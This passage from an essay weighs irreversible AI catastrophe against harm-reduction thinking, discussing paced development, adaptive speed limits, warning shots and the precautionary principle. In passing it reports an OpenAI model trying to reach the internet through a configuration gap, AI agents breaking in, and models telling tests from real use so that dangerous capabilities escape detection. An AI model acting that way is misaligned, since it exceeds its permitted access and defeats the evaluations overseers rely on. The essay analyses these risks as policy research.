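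Gan proposes that the company work only on safety at first, then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so after a year's delay it can repeat the capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety work. One version of the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity at which the company can keep both promises. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the order matters for any measure against permanent harm, because protection that arrives after the dangerous step is no use.

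### Learning by building

Sometimes people can learn about a project only by starting it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. In that case the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. They think environmental damage is usually different, because biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it. Even where building is the only way to learn, the policy depends on how much building is needed, since a few test wells might reveal as much as a full oilfield.

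OpenAI's argument for gradual release treats AI more like the oilfield. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to imagine artificial general intelligence as a sudden leap, which people could practise for only by being extremely cautious with weaker systems. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

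Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that OpenAI's post subtly favours releasing a system unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would be dangerous for a harm that appears only once. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* was more guarded. It said that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans.

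In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, regulators and companies learn both by doing, which risks expanding a dangerous technology that they can't shrink again, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period and changes as evidence arrives. It gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and a wide range of attitudes to risk. A company that chooses to stay below the limit also keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives later.

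They concede that the 2023 public call to pause large AI experiments now seems premature, since continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. But their result does not fully cover a catastrophe such as extinction. In their model, a harmful technology does damage in each period while people keep learning about it, but extinction would leave no later periods. Speed limits suit harms that build up gradually, and they would also help against a sudden harm if a warning came first.

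### Whether small incidents warn of large ones

*Preparing for a warning shot* points out that an AI catastrophe without warning now looks less likely than early arguments about AI safety often assumed. The events of 2026 support this, since the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents fell well short of a catastrophe but still led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards.

*Will there be warning shots?* gives two reasons to doubt that this kind of learning will be enough. One is that developers don't understand AI systems as well as engineers understand a spacecraft. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and the fire's severity to the pure oxygen in the cabin, because they understood every component. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour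 becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

Some failures in 2026 had ordinary causes that engineers could find and fix, such as the configuration mistake that let an OpenAI model reach the internet. But closing that gap does not explain why the model tried to use it, and a more capable model might find a gap that nobody has noticed.

The other reason is that the incidents people survive will come from weaker systems. An AI that could defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes first, so the obvious disasters would be of a different kind. The supplement compares this to evolution, in which an ape a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. People might also draw the wrong lesson from these disasters. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they should hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

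The comparison assumes that dangerous abilities arrive abruptly, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute. If they arrive gradually, companies may see failed attempts to escape control before successful ones, but this is not guaranteed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A test that a model recognises has the same defect as the smoking machine that measured low-tar cigarettes, because the behaviour it records differs from behaviour in use.

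Small incidents are therefore most informative about dangers that share their causes. Break-ins by AI agents are good evidence about security and monitoring, and they can reveal that a company's safeguards are worse than it thought. But they are weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against a much more capable system. A company that fixes the fault after each incident and then increases capability could have a steadily improving record until its first irreversible failure.

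Learning this way also raises an ethical problem. *Harm reduction in the USA* includes autonomy among its rules for research on people, meaning that participants decide what they take part in. Unlike people asked to join a study of drug users, the public cannot refuse exposure to a catastrophe that a company risks in order to learn from its systems.

### Vague fears and proven gains

Supporters of harm reduction have long faced warnings about distant consequences. An essay introducing them to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the most effective ways of doing good, cites the claim that milder drugs are "gateways" to dangerous ones. Opponents of harm reduction have used this claim to block services that would help people now. Many effective altruists give future people the same weight as people alive today, which might make them receptive to the claim.

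The essay lets policymakers consider future risks, but calls for explicit estimates before they let a conjectured risk outweigh immediate, well-evidenced gains. It also favors reversible policies, such as piloting supervised drug consumption sites, or allowing low-risk nicotine products while tracking how many young people take them up. This is good advice for drug policy, where officials could detect a feared rise in drug use, at least roughly, and respond.

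Harm reduction works less well when the feared outcome is permanent, because no trial could reveal the outcome without causing it. Waiting for good evidence would then mean acting too late. International environmental policy has a different rule for such cases. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote the Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible damage.

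Explicit estimates don't solve the problem either, because a large enough loss can dominate any calculation. Suppose a programme saves 1,000 lives, and someone fears that it might contribute to the death of all eight billion people. On expected deaths alone, the feared loss outweighs the lives saved once its probability exceeds one in eight million. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, and a critic could just as easily invent an equally small chance that cancelling the programme would lead to extinction. The essay is right that fears of this kind should not be enough to block a programme.

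The fear of an AI catastrophe is different because people building the technology take it seriously. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, but that the company would operate as if they were existential. Opponents of AI are therefore not inventing the danger, although nobody has measured it. The gains from AI safety methods are also less certain than those from needle exchange, since researchers have yet to test these methods on the systems that would be most dangerous. The essay's rule assumes that the gains are proven and only the fears are conjectural, but here both are conjectural.

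Harm reduction's preference for reversible policies still applies to AI, and it is a form of Arrow and Fisher's argument. For drugs, it favours opening a site and watching the results. For frontier AI, it often favours holding back, because a company can restart a paused training run but cannot undo a catastrophe. A pause is not fully reversible, since rivals may take the lead in the meantime, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. But those losses are usually smaller than a catastrophe and easier to recover from.

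The same preference applies to safety research itself. A city can close a needle exchange that turns out to do harm, but nobody can take back a published safety method from the companies using it if it turns out to lead developers to take more risks. Researchers who want to follow the essay's advice would have to study how developers are likely to respond before they publish.
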